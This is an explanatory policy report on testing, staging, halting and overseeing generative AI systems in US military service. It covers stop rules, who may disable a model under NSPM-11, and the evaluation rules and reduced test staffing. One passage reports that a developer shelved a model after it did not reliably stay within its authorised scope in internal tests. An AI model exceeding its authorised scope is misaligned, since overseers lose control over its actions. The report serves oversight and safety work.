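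Human-system integration testing covers 13 topics, including workload, usability, users' knowledge of the system's limits, and whether their trust matches the system's performance. CDAO arranges the topics by the stages of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of decision-making. It advises testers to evaluate training with representative service members, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. CDAO found no ready-made measurements for two topics, explanations of the AI's output and unexpected behaviour that emerges in use.

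CDAO uses "operational testing" to mean any test under realistic mission conditions, from early development through the formal test before fielding. It wants realistic tests early because a model trained on unrepresentative data can look effective if the test data is unrepresentative in the same way.

The frameworks depend on access that a program may not have. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from AI research are inadequate for Pentagon programs because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. The Department of Defense warns that in standard contract language, "software" may not include the trained model and "data" may not include the data used to train and test it. A program office that discovers this after signing the contract may have to test the assistant using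 only its inputs and outputs.

### What the 2025 guidebook adds

The guidebook advises government teams that conduct technical tests during development. Its main addition is a distinction between average and worst-case performance. Testers of a conventional radar can measure it at 10 and 20 kilometres and estimate its performance at 15, because performance usually changes smoothly between the two. Where performance changes abruptly, as an aircraft's does near the speed of sound, engineers can use physics to predict where to test. The Department of Defense warns that machine-learning models often lack this smoothness. Small changes in input can cause large changes in output, and failures can occur at scattered points between those tested.

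An average error rate can hide frequent errors for a particular unit. Suppose two reports in every 1,000 contain two grid references, one for the unit and one for the pickup, and the assistant uses the wrong one half the time. This would add only one error per 1,000 drafts to the average, but a unit that habitually reports this way would get the wrong grid reference in half its drafts.

A random sample of 500 reports would contain only about one such case. The guidebook therefore recommends adding a sequential search for failures to the usual statistical tests, with the tester using each result to choose the next test. A tester who sees the assistant confuse two references might add a third, then have the caller correct himself halfway through. The search can reveal a dangerous weakness, but it can't measure how often the weakness matters in service, because the tester chose the cases for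 their difficulty.

The guidebook also uses a table called the integrated decision support key to connect test results to decisions. The program manager draws it up early with the test organisations and lists the data each decision will need. For the assistant, one row might pair the error rate on live reports with the decision to let real operators use it. Testers also mark each test as a single event, a repeated one or a nearly continuous one. Machine-learning projects tend to need repeated tests because a team may train several models before it finds a satisfactory one, so a schedule that allows for only one round will probably be wrong.

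Service members may take part in the operational test only once the program has the necessary safety documents. Officials also hold a readiness review before the test. The guidebook tells programs to expect questions about unexpected behaviour, the conditions in which it occurred, and whether operators can promptly detect and stop it. These questions are relevant to the assistant, but the guidebook gives no specific procedure for generative models. It describes their testing as a discipline "still in its infancy" and leaves the topic to later releases.

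### Staged exposure

Control gates determine which environment the software is in. A program can also limit how many real missions depend on it. No missions depend on it in simulation or in parallel running, often called shadow mode, where the system receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. A limited group of users then relies on it before the program releases it more widely. CDAO recommends phased fielding to reduce risk, for example with selected users or a limited set of functions. It also recommends thresholds that trigger intervention after fielding.

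The evacuation headquarters could apply this approach. Its ten operators' desks each handle 50 of the 500 daily reports. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | Entry criterion | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The program has fixed the model version, standing instructions and place-name list | At least 1,980 of 2,000 drafts contain no harmful error, and testers have explained every failure |
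| Parallel running | The assistant receives live reports, and neither operators nor dispatchers can see its drafts | Over 14 days, or about 7,000 reports, the drafts contain harmful errors no more often than requests that operators write unaided |
| Limited group | Operators have passed a realistic exercise with the assistant, and the program manager has approved its use at one desk | Over 20 days, or about 1,000 requests, a second checker finds no harmful error in any request the operator approved |
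| Wider release | A rehearsal at full load has shown that every desk can return to manual drafting within a minute | After 30 days at all ten desks, harmful errors in drafts are no more frequent than in the limited group, and routine monitoring replaces daily review |

Testers would deliberately include many difficult reports in simulation, so the 1 percent failure rate the program tolerates there is not an estimate of the error rate in service. In parallel running, reviewers compare each draft with the operator's request and listen to the recording when the two differ. They also need to listen to a random sample of the cases where the two agree, since the operator and the assistant may have misheard the same word.

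The operational test is an exercise held between parallel running and the limited stage. It is needed because operators can't see the drafts during parallel running, so even a perfect result there doesn't show how carefully they will check drafts that could mislead them. In the exercise, actors report imaginary casualties and operators use the assistant as they would in war, without putting a real patient at risk.

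### What an unrealistic stage can miss

Suppose the program runs its simulation with the place-name list of a training area, where every village has a different name. In the war zone, three villages share one name. When a caller names the village without giving a grid reference, the assistant fills in the coordinates of whichever village the retrieval software returns first. All 2,000 simulated reports could pass without revealing this fault, because each name on the training list matches only one village. Running the simulation with the war zone's list would expose it with little extra work.

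Other differences are harder to remove. Actors in a quiet room don't sound like a frightened soldier beside a running engine, and added background noise reproduces only part of the difference. According to the Department of Defense, CDAO does not consider current simulations ready for mission-realistic testing of AI systems. Even a simulation that the Pentagon has accredited for conventional systems will probably need new accreditation for AI.

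Parallel running tests software on real inputs, but only for events that occur during the run. If mass-casualty attacks occur at random, on average once every 30 days, a 14-day run has a probability of e^(−14/30), or about 63 percent, of including none. The program could extend the run until an attack occurs, or replay recordings of earlier attacks.

The limited group may differ from later users. A commander is likely to choose an experienced volunteer on the day shift, who may catch mistakes that a tired replacement would approve. The second checker can also distort the result, because an operator who knows that someone will review every request may take more care, or less. Rotating the desk among ordinary operators on all shifts would address the choice of volunteer but not the checker's effect.

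One desk also produces only about 50 requests a day. At full release, an attack might bring 40 reports in ten minutes, most of what the single desk normally sees in a day. The drafts may arrive late, and operators with a queue of wounded soldiers may approve them after a glance. Artificial reports can test the computers at that pace before release. The headquarters would have to run the exercise at the same pace, with all ten desks staffed, to learn what the operators do.

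## Who can stop a test, refuse acceptance or withdraw a system

A control gate protects people only if someone can refuse to let a system pass it. This power is usually called stop-work authority, but the term can mean five different powers. A plan that grants stop-work authority has to specify which power it covers, because a person who can halt a test often has no authority over whether soldiers keep using the system.

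| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | Who can overrule it | How activity resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a test | The test organisation, usually through a test director or safety officer | A danger, or a fault nobody can explain | The test organisation's superiors | The developer explains or fixes the fault, and the testers accept the answer |
| Refusing to certify or accept | The official who signs the release or takes delivery | A product that falls short, or missing evidence of safety | A more senior official | The developer corrects the product, or the official accepts it with restrictions |
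| Barring full-rate production | Congress, through a law that binds the Secretary of Defense | Unfinished operational testing | Congress, by changing the law | The testers finish |
| Ordering a contractor to stop work | The government's contracting officer | Any reason, at any time | Not the contractor, which must comply at once | The officer cancels the order, or it expires |
| Withdrawing a fielded system | The commander who uses it, or the official who released it | Failures in service, or a change of policy | A higher commander or official | The same official releases it again, perhaps with new limits |

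American operational testers have less power to stop a test, refuse acceptance or withdraw a system than their independence might suggest. DOT&E can keep a listed program's operational test from starting by refusing to approve the plan, but afterwards it can only report what the test found. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) makes the heads of the services and agencies responsible even for the review that certifies a program as ready for its test.

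Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars a program from going beyond low-rate production until it finishes its initial operational testing, but doesn't require the system to pass. The law's definitions, reproduced in the Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, also limit the bar for major programs to those that acquire a weapon system large enough to count as a "major system". The bar would not normally cover a language model that drafts documents.

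Low-rate production can also last for years. Its legal purposes include supplying units for the operational test and preparing the factory for larger numbers. The F-35 fighter entered production in 2006 and, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reached full-rate production only in March 2024. Software has no real equivalent of a production rate, since a program can reach every user on the day of its release.

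The fourth power comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rules. Its clause *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (1989) lets the contracting officer order a company in writing to stop all or part of its work for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. Before the period ends, the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work it covers. If the officer cancels the order or lets it expire, the company resumes work and can claim more time or money if the stoppage raised its costs. The order doesn't stop people from using software the company has already delivered.

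### The Chinook: a test centre that could ground only its own aircraft

In the early 1990s Boeing upgraded the Royal Air Force's Chinook helicopters to the HC-2 (or Mk2) standard, which included a computer that controlled the engines (FADEC). Britain's military test centre at Boscombe Down assessed the aircraft and made recommendations, but two officials outside the centre made the decisions. The Controller Aircraft, in the defence ministry's purchasing branch, issued a release that set out the aircraft's limits. The Assistant Chief of the Air Staff then authorised the squadrons to use it.

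The ministry hired a contractor, EDS-Scicon, to review the FADEC code. EDS-Scicon examined less than 20 percent of it, found 485 anomalies and abandoned the assessment, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. An anomaly in a code review doesn't always make an engine misbehave, so the count is a poor measure of how dangerous the software was. One of the findings, described in extracts in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010), was that part of the backup control worked only because of an undocumented feature of the processor. Hawker Siddeley, which wrote the software, gave an assurance that the code behaved correctly, but EDS-Scicon was not satisfied.

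Boscombe Down told the ministry in 1993 that it could not support the release. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), a government-commissioned independent inquiry, lists the reasons, including the test centre's inability to verify the engine software and what it called an "unquantifiable risk". Lord Vivian told the House of Lords that Boscombe Down had also recommended rewriting the software (Hansard, 2002).

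The Controller Aircraft released the helicopter on 9 November 1993 without a rewrite, subject to restrictions that Boscombe Down had proposed. Crews had to make extra checks before each flight and limit the aircraft's weight to 18 tonnes so that it could still land if one engine failed. If an engine switched to its backup control or behaved oddly, they had to land as soon as possible. Boscombe Down also warned them that the "Engine Fail" light could come on falsely, in which case it should go out after 12 seconds.

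Computer Weekly, which campaigned on the case, gave a parliamentary committee two reasons why the ministry had not ordered the rewrite. A rewrite would have disrupted the upgrade's timetable when the number of available Chinooks was at a record low, and, according to an internal memo the magazine cited, senior RAF officers thought Boscombe Down was exaggerating.

On 2 June 1994, an RAF Chinook HC-2 helicopter flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people aboard. The squadron had received it two days earlier. That month, the test centre at Boscombe Down suspended its own trial flights while it waited for the manufacturers to explain technical problems. The RAF's other HC-2s kept flying because suspending trials did not cancel the aircraft's release to service. The test centre resumed trials in October, after accepting the manufacturers' explanations, and added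 no new limits.

The dispute about the crash lasted 17 years. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the crew had most probably chosen too slow a climb to clear the high ground, but did not find them negligent. Two senior officers overruled the board and found both pilots grossly negligent. The Ministry of Defence defended that finding and held that a catastrophic technical failure could not have gone unnoticed in flight.

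The physical evidence gives the software theory little support. The investigator who examined the wreckage concluded that both engines were working normally, and found no sign of a malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter. But the helicopter carried no voice or data recorder, and fire had damaged most of the wreckage. The investigator said he could not verify that the aircraft had been working properly before the impact.

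Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in 2000 that the FADEC problems made it "very difficult to rule out categorically" that a technical fault had contributed to the crash, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Chinook*. A House of Lords committee found in 2002 that the case against the pilots fell short of the required proof, and Philip and colleagues recommended in 2011 that the ministry set aside the negligence finding. None of them found that software had caused the crash. The Register (2010) argues that later service has conclusively shown the system to be safe, but concedes that subsequent modifications may explain this.

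The crash therefore does not prove that overruling the testers caused the 29 deaths. The earlier decision to overrule them is easier to judge. Boscombe Down had objected that it could not tell how likely a failure was. The restrictions reduced the harm a failure would do, but they did not supply that information. Full release followed only in September 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the software.

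### The F-35: a customer that refused delivery

The F-35 program office, which buys the fighter for the United States and its partners, had more direct power because it could refuse jets and withhold money. In July 2023 it stopped accepting new aircraft with Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a package of hardware and software that gives the jet more computing power and memory. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, was supposed to have delivered the software before then, but flight tests had revealed unstable code. Aviation Week's *F-35 Delivery Freeze Complicated By Software Doubts, Hardware Shortages* reports that in December the head of the office still could not predict when the problem would end. BNN Bloomberg's *Lockheed F-35 Won’t Get Its Delayed Upgrade Until 2025* cites a GAO finding that some test pilots had to restart their entire radar and electronic warfare systems in flight.

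Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft during the halt and parked them. By July 2024 about 100 were waiting, and the Pentagon was withholding about $7 million for each, Defense One reported. The halt delayed the company's money and left the air forces without the jets. Defense One's *F-35s are piling up on Lockheed tarmacs* (2024) also reported a GAO warning that storing so many in one place created further risks.

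That month the program office began accepting jets provisionally, with a "truncated" version of the software. The office had settled on these terms:

- The jets could fly training missions only. Combat missions would have to wait until 2025 at the earliest, according to Navy Times' *Lockheed running out of parking space amid F-35 delays, says watchdog*.
- The government withheld about $5 million per aircraft and would release parts of it as the jets passed set tests, including the validation of their weapons. These figures come from Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise*.
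- From July 2025 the program would start to update the accepted aircraft with software capable of limited combat.

Officials defended the compromise by saying that a jet with some capability was better than none. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) suggests that the program's financial incentives put less pressure on the manufacturer than they might have. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, mainly because of TR-3. The company could deliver up to 60 days late and still earn part of its bonus for on-time delivery. In September 2025, the company planned to begin delivering combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026, three years behind schedule.

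Both programs overcame the refusal by restricting use, but the F-35's restriction suited the problem much better. Training flights don't need a reliable weapons system, but the Chinook crews needed their engines on every flight, whether the helicopter weighed 18 tonnes or 24. A program office that wants to accept a generative model provisionally should look for uses where the suspected fault would do little harm. For example, the hypothetical evacuation headquarters could use its assistant for routine transfers between hospitals, where a second call can correct a wrong location before anyone is in danger.

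### The no-disable clause and the dispute behind it

A company that hosts a language model can change it or switch it off remotely, whereas the supplier of a conventional program usually loses control of a copy once the customer has installed it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system on which American forces depend. The same paragraph requires agencies to test the systems they adopt.

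As far as the law allows, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year each.

The clause followed the dispute that kept Anthropic's Claude off GenAI.mil. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz attribute the dispute to the company's refusal to drop its two contractual limits, one on lethal autonomous weapons and the other on domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

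The government's case rests on accountability and on its dependence on AI suppliers. Voters choose a president, who directs the commanders, and the White House wants responsibility for the use of AI to stay in that chain. It argues that company executives, who are outside the chain, would hold an unelected veto if they could decide during a military campaign that a lawful operation breaks their terms. The memorandum therefore calls for a supply chain that nobody can cut off in a conflict.

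One argument for letting the company set limits is that the Pentagon's own lawyers would be the first to interpret the word "lawful", in operations that outsiders may not hear about for years, while a written limit in the contract provides a check beforehand. A supplier may also know of weaknesses in its model that make some legal uses reckless. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should set the limits. He says the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to do so. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it. He also asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National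 Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights.

A contractual limit on use is different from an off switch, although the two were mixed up in this dispute. Anthropic could have kept both of its limits without the technical ability to disable Claude, but it would then have had to enforce them in court. Nguyen and Horowitz don't mention the company ever switching off a model in military use.

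### Who is left to stop a faulty model

The clause could stop a developer from quickly withdrawing a faulty model. The developer is often the first to learn of a fault, because it sees complaints from all its customers and knows what it recently changed. Suppose the developer of the evacuation assistant's model discovers that a new version sometimes drops the word "not". In ordinary commercial service, it could withdraw the version within minutes. Under the memorandum, if "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to the whole list, the developer may disable the model once an official agrees. If the phrase applies only to modifications, the developer may not have the ability to disable it at all.

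The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* and Nguyen both take the first reading. Under that reading, a contract could approve a shutdown in advance for certain emergencies or name an official who can approve one at any hour. Under the second, the developer can only telephone a warning. The developer has to know whom to call under either reading.

The memorandum leaves commanders and agency heads accountable. It also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and "take corrective action as needed", but it doesn't specify who must be able to switch a system off. The other powers are poor substitutes for that authority. DOT&E can report a fault but can't withdraw the model. A broad stop-work order from a contracting officer would halt the developer's repairs while operators kept using the faulty version.

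Terminating the developer's contract could remove the model from every unit at once, including those where it works well. If a headquarters' staff have forgotten how to draft by hand, that would disrupt their work as much as the vendor shutting the model off. The one-year exceptions give them some time to prepare.

Developers can still decline to release a model that nobody depends on yet. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision itself, so it could act quickly. It could also reverse the decision just as quickly, without an outside tester's consent.

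Boscombe Down was in nearly the opposite position, because it judged independently but had no power over the release. A military program should try to combine independence with power by letting independent testers refuse a new version and allowing only a named senior official to overrule them, in writing. For a model already in service, somebody close to its users has to be able to act within minutes.

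### A stop rule for the evacuation assistant

A stop rule specifies in advance what will halt a system, so that the officer on duty doesn't have to argue about it at the time. The rule below, like the headquarters, is invented. It assumes that the program accepted the assistant on evidence of one harmful error per 1,000 drafts, or one every two days.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Reviewers confirm four or more harmful errors in the drafts of one calendar day |
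| Holder | The duty operations officer, who needs nobody's permission and may also halt the assistant on a credible warning from the developer. Any operator may stop using it at his or her own desk |
| Overruling | Only the commander of the headquarters, in writing, with reasons |
| Fallback | Operators telephone urgent cases to the dispatcher at once and write all requests by hand |
| Restart | Testers have reproduced the fault and confirmed the repair, or have looked for a cause and found none. In either case, the assistant then drafts 1,000 live reports that dispatchers cannot see, with no more than three harmful errors. An independent tester recommends the restart and the commander signs |

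A trigger of four harmful errors a day balances false alarms against missed faults. If these errors occur independently at an average of 0.5 a day, their daily count follows a Poisson distribution, and about 0.18 percent of days will have four or more. The assistant would therefore halt needlessly about once in 19 months. If a bad update raised the error rate tenfold, to five a day, the trigger would have a 73 percent chance of halting the assistant on the first day and a 93 percent chance by the end of the second. A trigger of three would catch the bad update a little sooner, but it would also cause a false halt about every 70 days, and operators might soon stop taking halts seriously.

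The same calculation supports the restart condition. Over 1,000 drafts, an assistant at its accepted error rate makes one harmful error on average and has a 98 percent chance of passing, while one whose error rate is still ten times higher has a 1 percent chance.

This assumes that reviewers find every harmful error on the day it occurs, which they won't unless the headquarters has organised its monitoring for that purpose.

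### When a halt costs lives

The strongest practical argument against making it easy to halt a system is that wounded soldiers and busy pilots still need equipment. Britain faced this problem with another version of the Chinook, the Mk3. Boeing delivered eight of the helicopters in 2001, but the Ministry of Defence kept them in storage because it had no access to the source code it needed to show that they were airworthy. In the UK Parliament's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), the chairman of the Public Accounts Committee said that this had contributed to a shortage of helicopters in Afghanistan and increased the risk to British troops.

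But he was angry about the original purchase, not the refusal to fly. A contract with rights to the code might have avoided the choice between an unproven helicopter and none. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters* also blames slow progress after delivery. The lesson applies to a program office that buys a model without access to the evidence it will need for testing. When someone later refuses to certify the model, people will blame the refusal for the delay.

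Whether a halt saves lives depends on how well people manage without the system. Suppose that operators in the evacuation headquarters, working by hand, send a request with a harmful error once in every 2,000 reports, or once every four days. With the assistant, one draft in 1,000 contains such an error and operators catch nine out of ten, so a wrong request goes out once every 20 days. If the assistant made harmful errors three times as often, a wrong request would go out about once a week, and a halt would still increase the number of wrong requests. A halt would reduce that number only if the assistant's error rate rose more than fivefold. After a tenfold rise, for example, a wrong request would go out every two days.

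The daily trigger suits these figures because a threefold rise would set it off only about once in 15 days. But it depends heavily on the operators. If they caught only half of the errors, the assistant at its normal rate would be no safer than working by hand, and counting bad drafts would never show this.

The comparison also has to include delay. Suppose a handwritten request takes four minutes and an assisted one takes two. After a tenfold rise in errors, a halt would prevent one wrong request every four days but would also slow 2,000 requests by two minutes each over the same period. That delay could easily do more harm than the one wrong request, so under the fallback, operators telephone urgent cases first and write the request afterwards.

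A surge is harder to manage. If 40 reports arrived in ten minutes, ten operators working by hand could complete about 25 of them, and the last callers would wait about six minutes for an operator, compared with almost no wait with the assistant. The duty officer could reduce the delay by halting only the part that had failed. If all four errors were wrong locations, operators could type the location themselves and keep the assistant's drafts for everything else, provided the program had built the screen to allow it and the operators had practised.

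## What official rules now require of generative models

A program manager looking for guidance on testing an AI system before fielding it would start with the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). DOT&E issued the manual, effective 9 December 2024, for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway. Its opening section excludes generative models, so it is of limited help in testing them.

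### The AI test manual and its exclusion

For the systems the manual covers, testers must examine the trained model together with the other components and the people who use it, and may also examine it alone. They evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. They must also attack the system, for example by corrupting its data or manipulating its inputs to cause errors. The program must withhold some test data from the developer and plan how to monitor the system in service.

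The program manager must get the testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers help write the contract so that the developer has to share its datasets, trained parameters and training methods. The test strategy must include a "model card", a short document that describes what the model can do, where it fails and how well it scored.

Paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) and "other advanced types of AI". The department promises to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature. For now, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers.

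The manual's standard measures are easy to calculate when the correct answers are known. Suppose callers to the invented evacuation headquarters mention 100 hazards, and the assistant's drafts include 96 of them plus 24 that nobody mentioned. Recall, the share of mentioned hazards that the drafts include, is 96 percent. Precision, the share of hazards in the drafts that callers mentioned, is 96 out of 120, or 80 percent. A free-text description of a wound is much harder to score, because many wordings would be right and a missing "not" could make any of them dangerous.

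The boundary between covered and excluded systems is less clear than the paragraph suggests. Test plans must allow for conditions that push a system outside its expected bounds, and the manual's examples include hallucinations, a fault usually associated with the generative models it excludes. The manual would also cover only part of the evacuation assistant. It applies to the speech-recognition software if the developer trained that software on recordings with correct transcripts, because this counts as supervised learning. It excludes the language model that turns the transcript into a request, although either component could introduce a harmful error.

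The exclusion doesn't prohibit fielding a generative model. A program manager can still write the manual's requirements into the assistant's test strategy and contract, which would be sensible. DOT&E may revise the text at any time, so a program office should check for a newer edition before relying on the exclusion.

### The general rules that remain

A generative model inside a military system is software, so the general rules apply to it. DoDI 5000.98 requires programs to plan, fund, carry out and report operational tests. The software manual's control gates and MIL-STD-882E's levels of rigour also apply. None of these rules specifies how many prompts to try or how to judge answers that vary.

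The rules also depend on somebody running a program. The AI manual, for instance, covers systems that the department acquires through its formal purchasing process. If a medical sergeant set up a custom agent on GenAI.mil to sort casualty reports by urgency, the agent would be safety-critical from its first day of use. But because the military would have bought nothing new, probably nobody would write a test strategy, appoint a test team or hold a gate review.

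One recent rule addresses both generative AI and safety, but it covers only code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. If a language model wrote the program that displays evacuation requests, a person would have to approve that code, but the instruction doesn't require anyone to approve requests that a language model writes.

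### From Task Force Lima to a 30-day target

The Pentagon began by studying generative AI through Task Force Lima, a group it set up within CDAO in August 2023 to collect possible uses, assess their risks and recommend safeguards. The group closed in December 2024, the same month the AI test manual took effect. Its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, had the job of getting generative AI tools into use quickly.

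The department's January 2026 AI strategy set a target of fielding new models from leading developers within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. A January memo committed the department to becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to an NPR story carried by KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

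The 30-day target would be hard to reconcile with careful staging if it applied to every use. In the hypothetical plan for the evacuation assistant, a new version spends 14 days in parallel running and 20 days at a single desk, so it could not reach all ten desks within 30 days even if it passed every test the first time. But the department can make a model available without requiring every unit to adopt it. GenAI.mil could offer a new model for memos within 30 days while the headquarters kept the version it had tested, provided the supplier still supported that version.

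### What Congress has ordered

Congress has set a slower timetable. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to form a team, led by CDAO, to assess the AI models that the department uses. The team must produce a common framework for these assessments by June 2027, 18 months after GenAI.mil opened. The department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

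Section 904 of the same act requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties.

In its fiscal year 2027 bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that section 917 would give the command its own budget line, some power to buy equipment and authority over operational tests. When the article appeared, only the Senate committee's version of the bill contained this section. If it becomes law, a single commander could be responsible both for fielding autonomous systems quickly and for the tests that might delay them.

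### The testing clauses of NSPM-11

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum contains the broadest testing requirement. Its "assurance" pillar applies to every AI technology that national security agencies adopt, with no exception for generative models. Agencies must ensure that each system is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must carry out testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

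The pillar doesn't state how much testing is enough, what result counts as a pass or who must approve it. The White House defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". The program is left to choose the requirements and the conditions, so it could call the evacuation assistant reliable after a trial with actors in a quiet room.

Section 5(f) is supposed to supply the missing detail. It gave the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until about 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods to two White House officials for review. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate" and at a suitable level of classification, so a lack of published methods after that date would not show that the deadline had been missed. If the methods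 are unpublished or classified, a university or small contractor could also be unable to read the methods for tests that its product must pass.

The methods may concentrate on security, because the section mentions high-security AI systems and the NSA's expertise is in signals intelligence and protecting networks. A method that showed nobody had tampered with the assistant's model would be useful, but it would not show whether the drafts contain the right grid references.

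The White House also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and for a joint strategy on AI risk within 120 days. In the same document, it rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The framework issued with that memorandum had required agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before using it. The new document creates no right enforceable in court, so pressure to comply has to come from within the government or from Congress.

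The rules differ in how easily the Pentagon can set them aside:

| Rule | Does it cover generative models? | What it requires | Could the January board waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4171 of Title 10 | Only within the larger programs it covers | Initial operational testing before full-rate production | No, it is a statute |
| FY2026 act, section 1533 | Yes | A framework by June 2027, then assessments of major systems | No, it is a statute |
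| NSPM-11 | Yes | Testing, with methods to follow | Presumably not, since the president ordered it |
| DoDI 5000.98 and the software manual | Yes, as software | Operational tests, control gates, a mission-based risk assessment | Apparently yes |
| MIL-STD-882E | Yes, as software | A level of rigour, or a recorded risk | Apparently yes |
| DoDM 5000.101 | No, until DOT&E updates it | Tests specific to AI | Apparently yes |

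The board could thus waive nearly all the rules that describe how to test, and the rules it can't waive mostly require only that testing happen. Some waivers may be reasonable, such as letting a program skip a duplicate review for a tool that drafts newsletters. For a safety-critical function, however, the board should at least have to state in writing which evidence the program will do without and who accepts the risk.

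### Directive 3000.09 and the software around a weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It requires realistic tests, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

In NSPM-11, the president ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days, by about 3 September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. News coverage up to 2 December did not report a new version. That day, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gave a detailed schedule for the Pentagon's planned robotics command but did not mention a revised directive. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force.

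It is uncertain how far that text covers a language model that helps officers choose targets, because such a model may never control a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The CSIS approach would bring more decision-support software under the directive's reviews. It could also impose those reviews on harmless components, such as a program that only converts map coordinates, unless the new definition excluded them.

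Military doctrine has meanwhile moved towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes unpublished targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The guidance anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges that such systems need clear ethical rules but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

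Under MIL-STD-882E, changing a person's role from approving actions to monitoring them would usually call for more testing, because the person can no longer prevent a mishap by doing nothing and must notice the fault and intervene in time.

### Fewer people to check

Testing requirements have little effect without staff to carry them out. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* summarises a June 2026 GAO audit of DOT&E. The May 2025 reorganisation cut the office's authorised civilian posts by 76 percent, from 126 to 30, and ended its contractor support within seven days. Early reports gave a smaller cut, "about half", for the office as a whole.

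The Pentagon's testing office may have reached its planned size by September 2025, when it had 45 positions. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reported that the plan had always been for 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Defense News, however, describes the 45 positions as a partial recovery.

DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programs had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole decrease. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle tier pathway. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use this pathway to avoid operational tests that the law requires elsewhere. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such programs.

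The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Updating the AI manual for generative models would seem to need expertise in those areas. The office did gain new units for cyber and space, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

The auditors concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but they did not identify a system that had done so. If oversight is limited, nobody may document the shortfalls, so the lack of a known case provides little reassurance.

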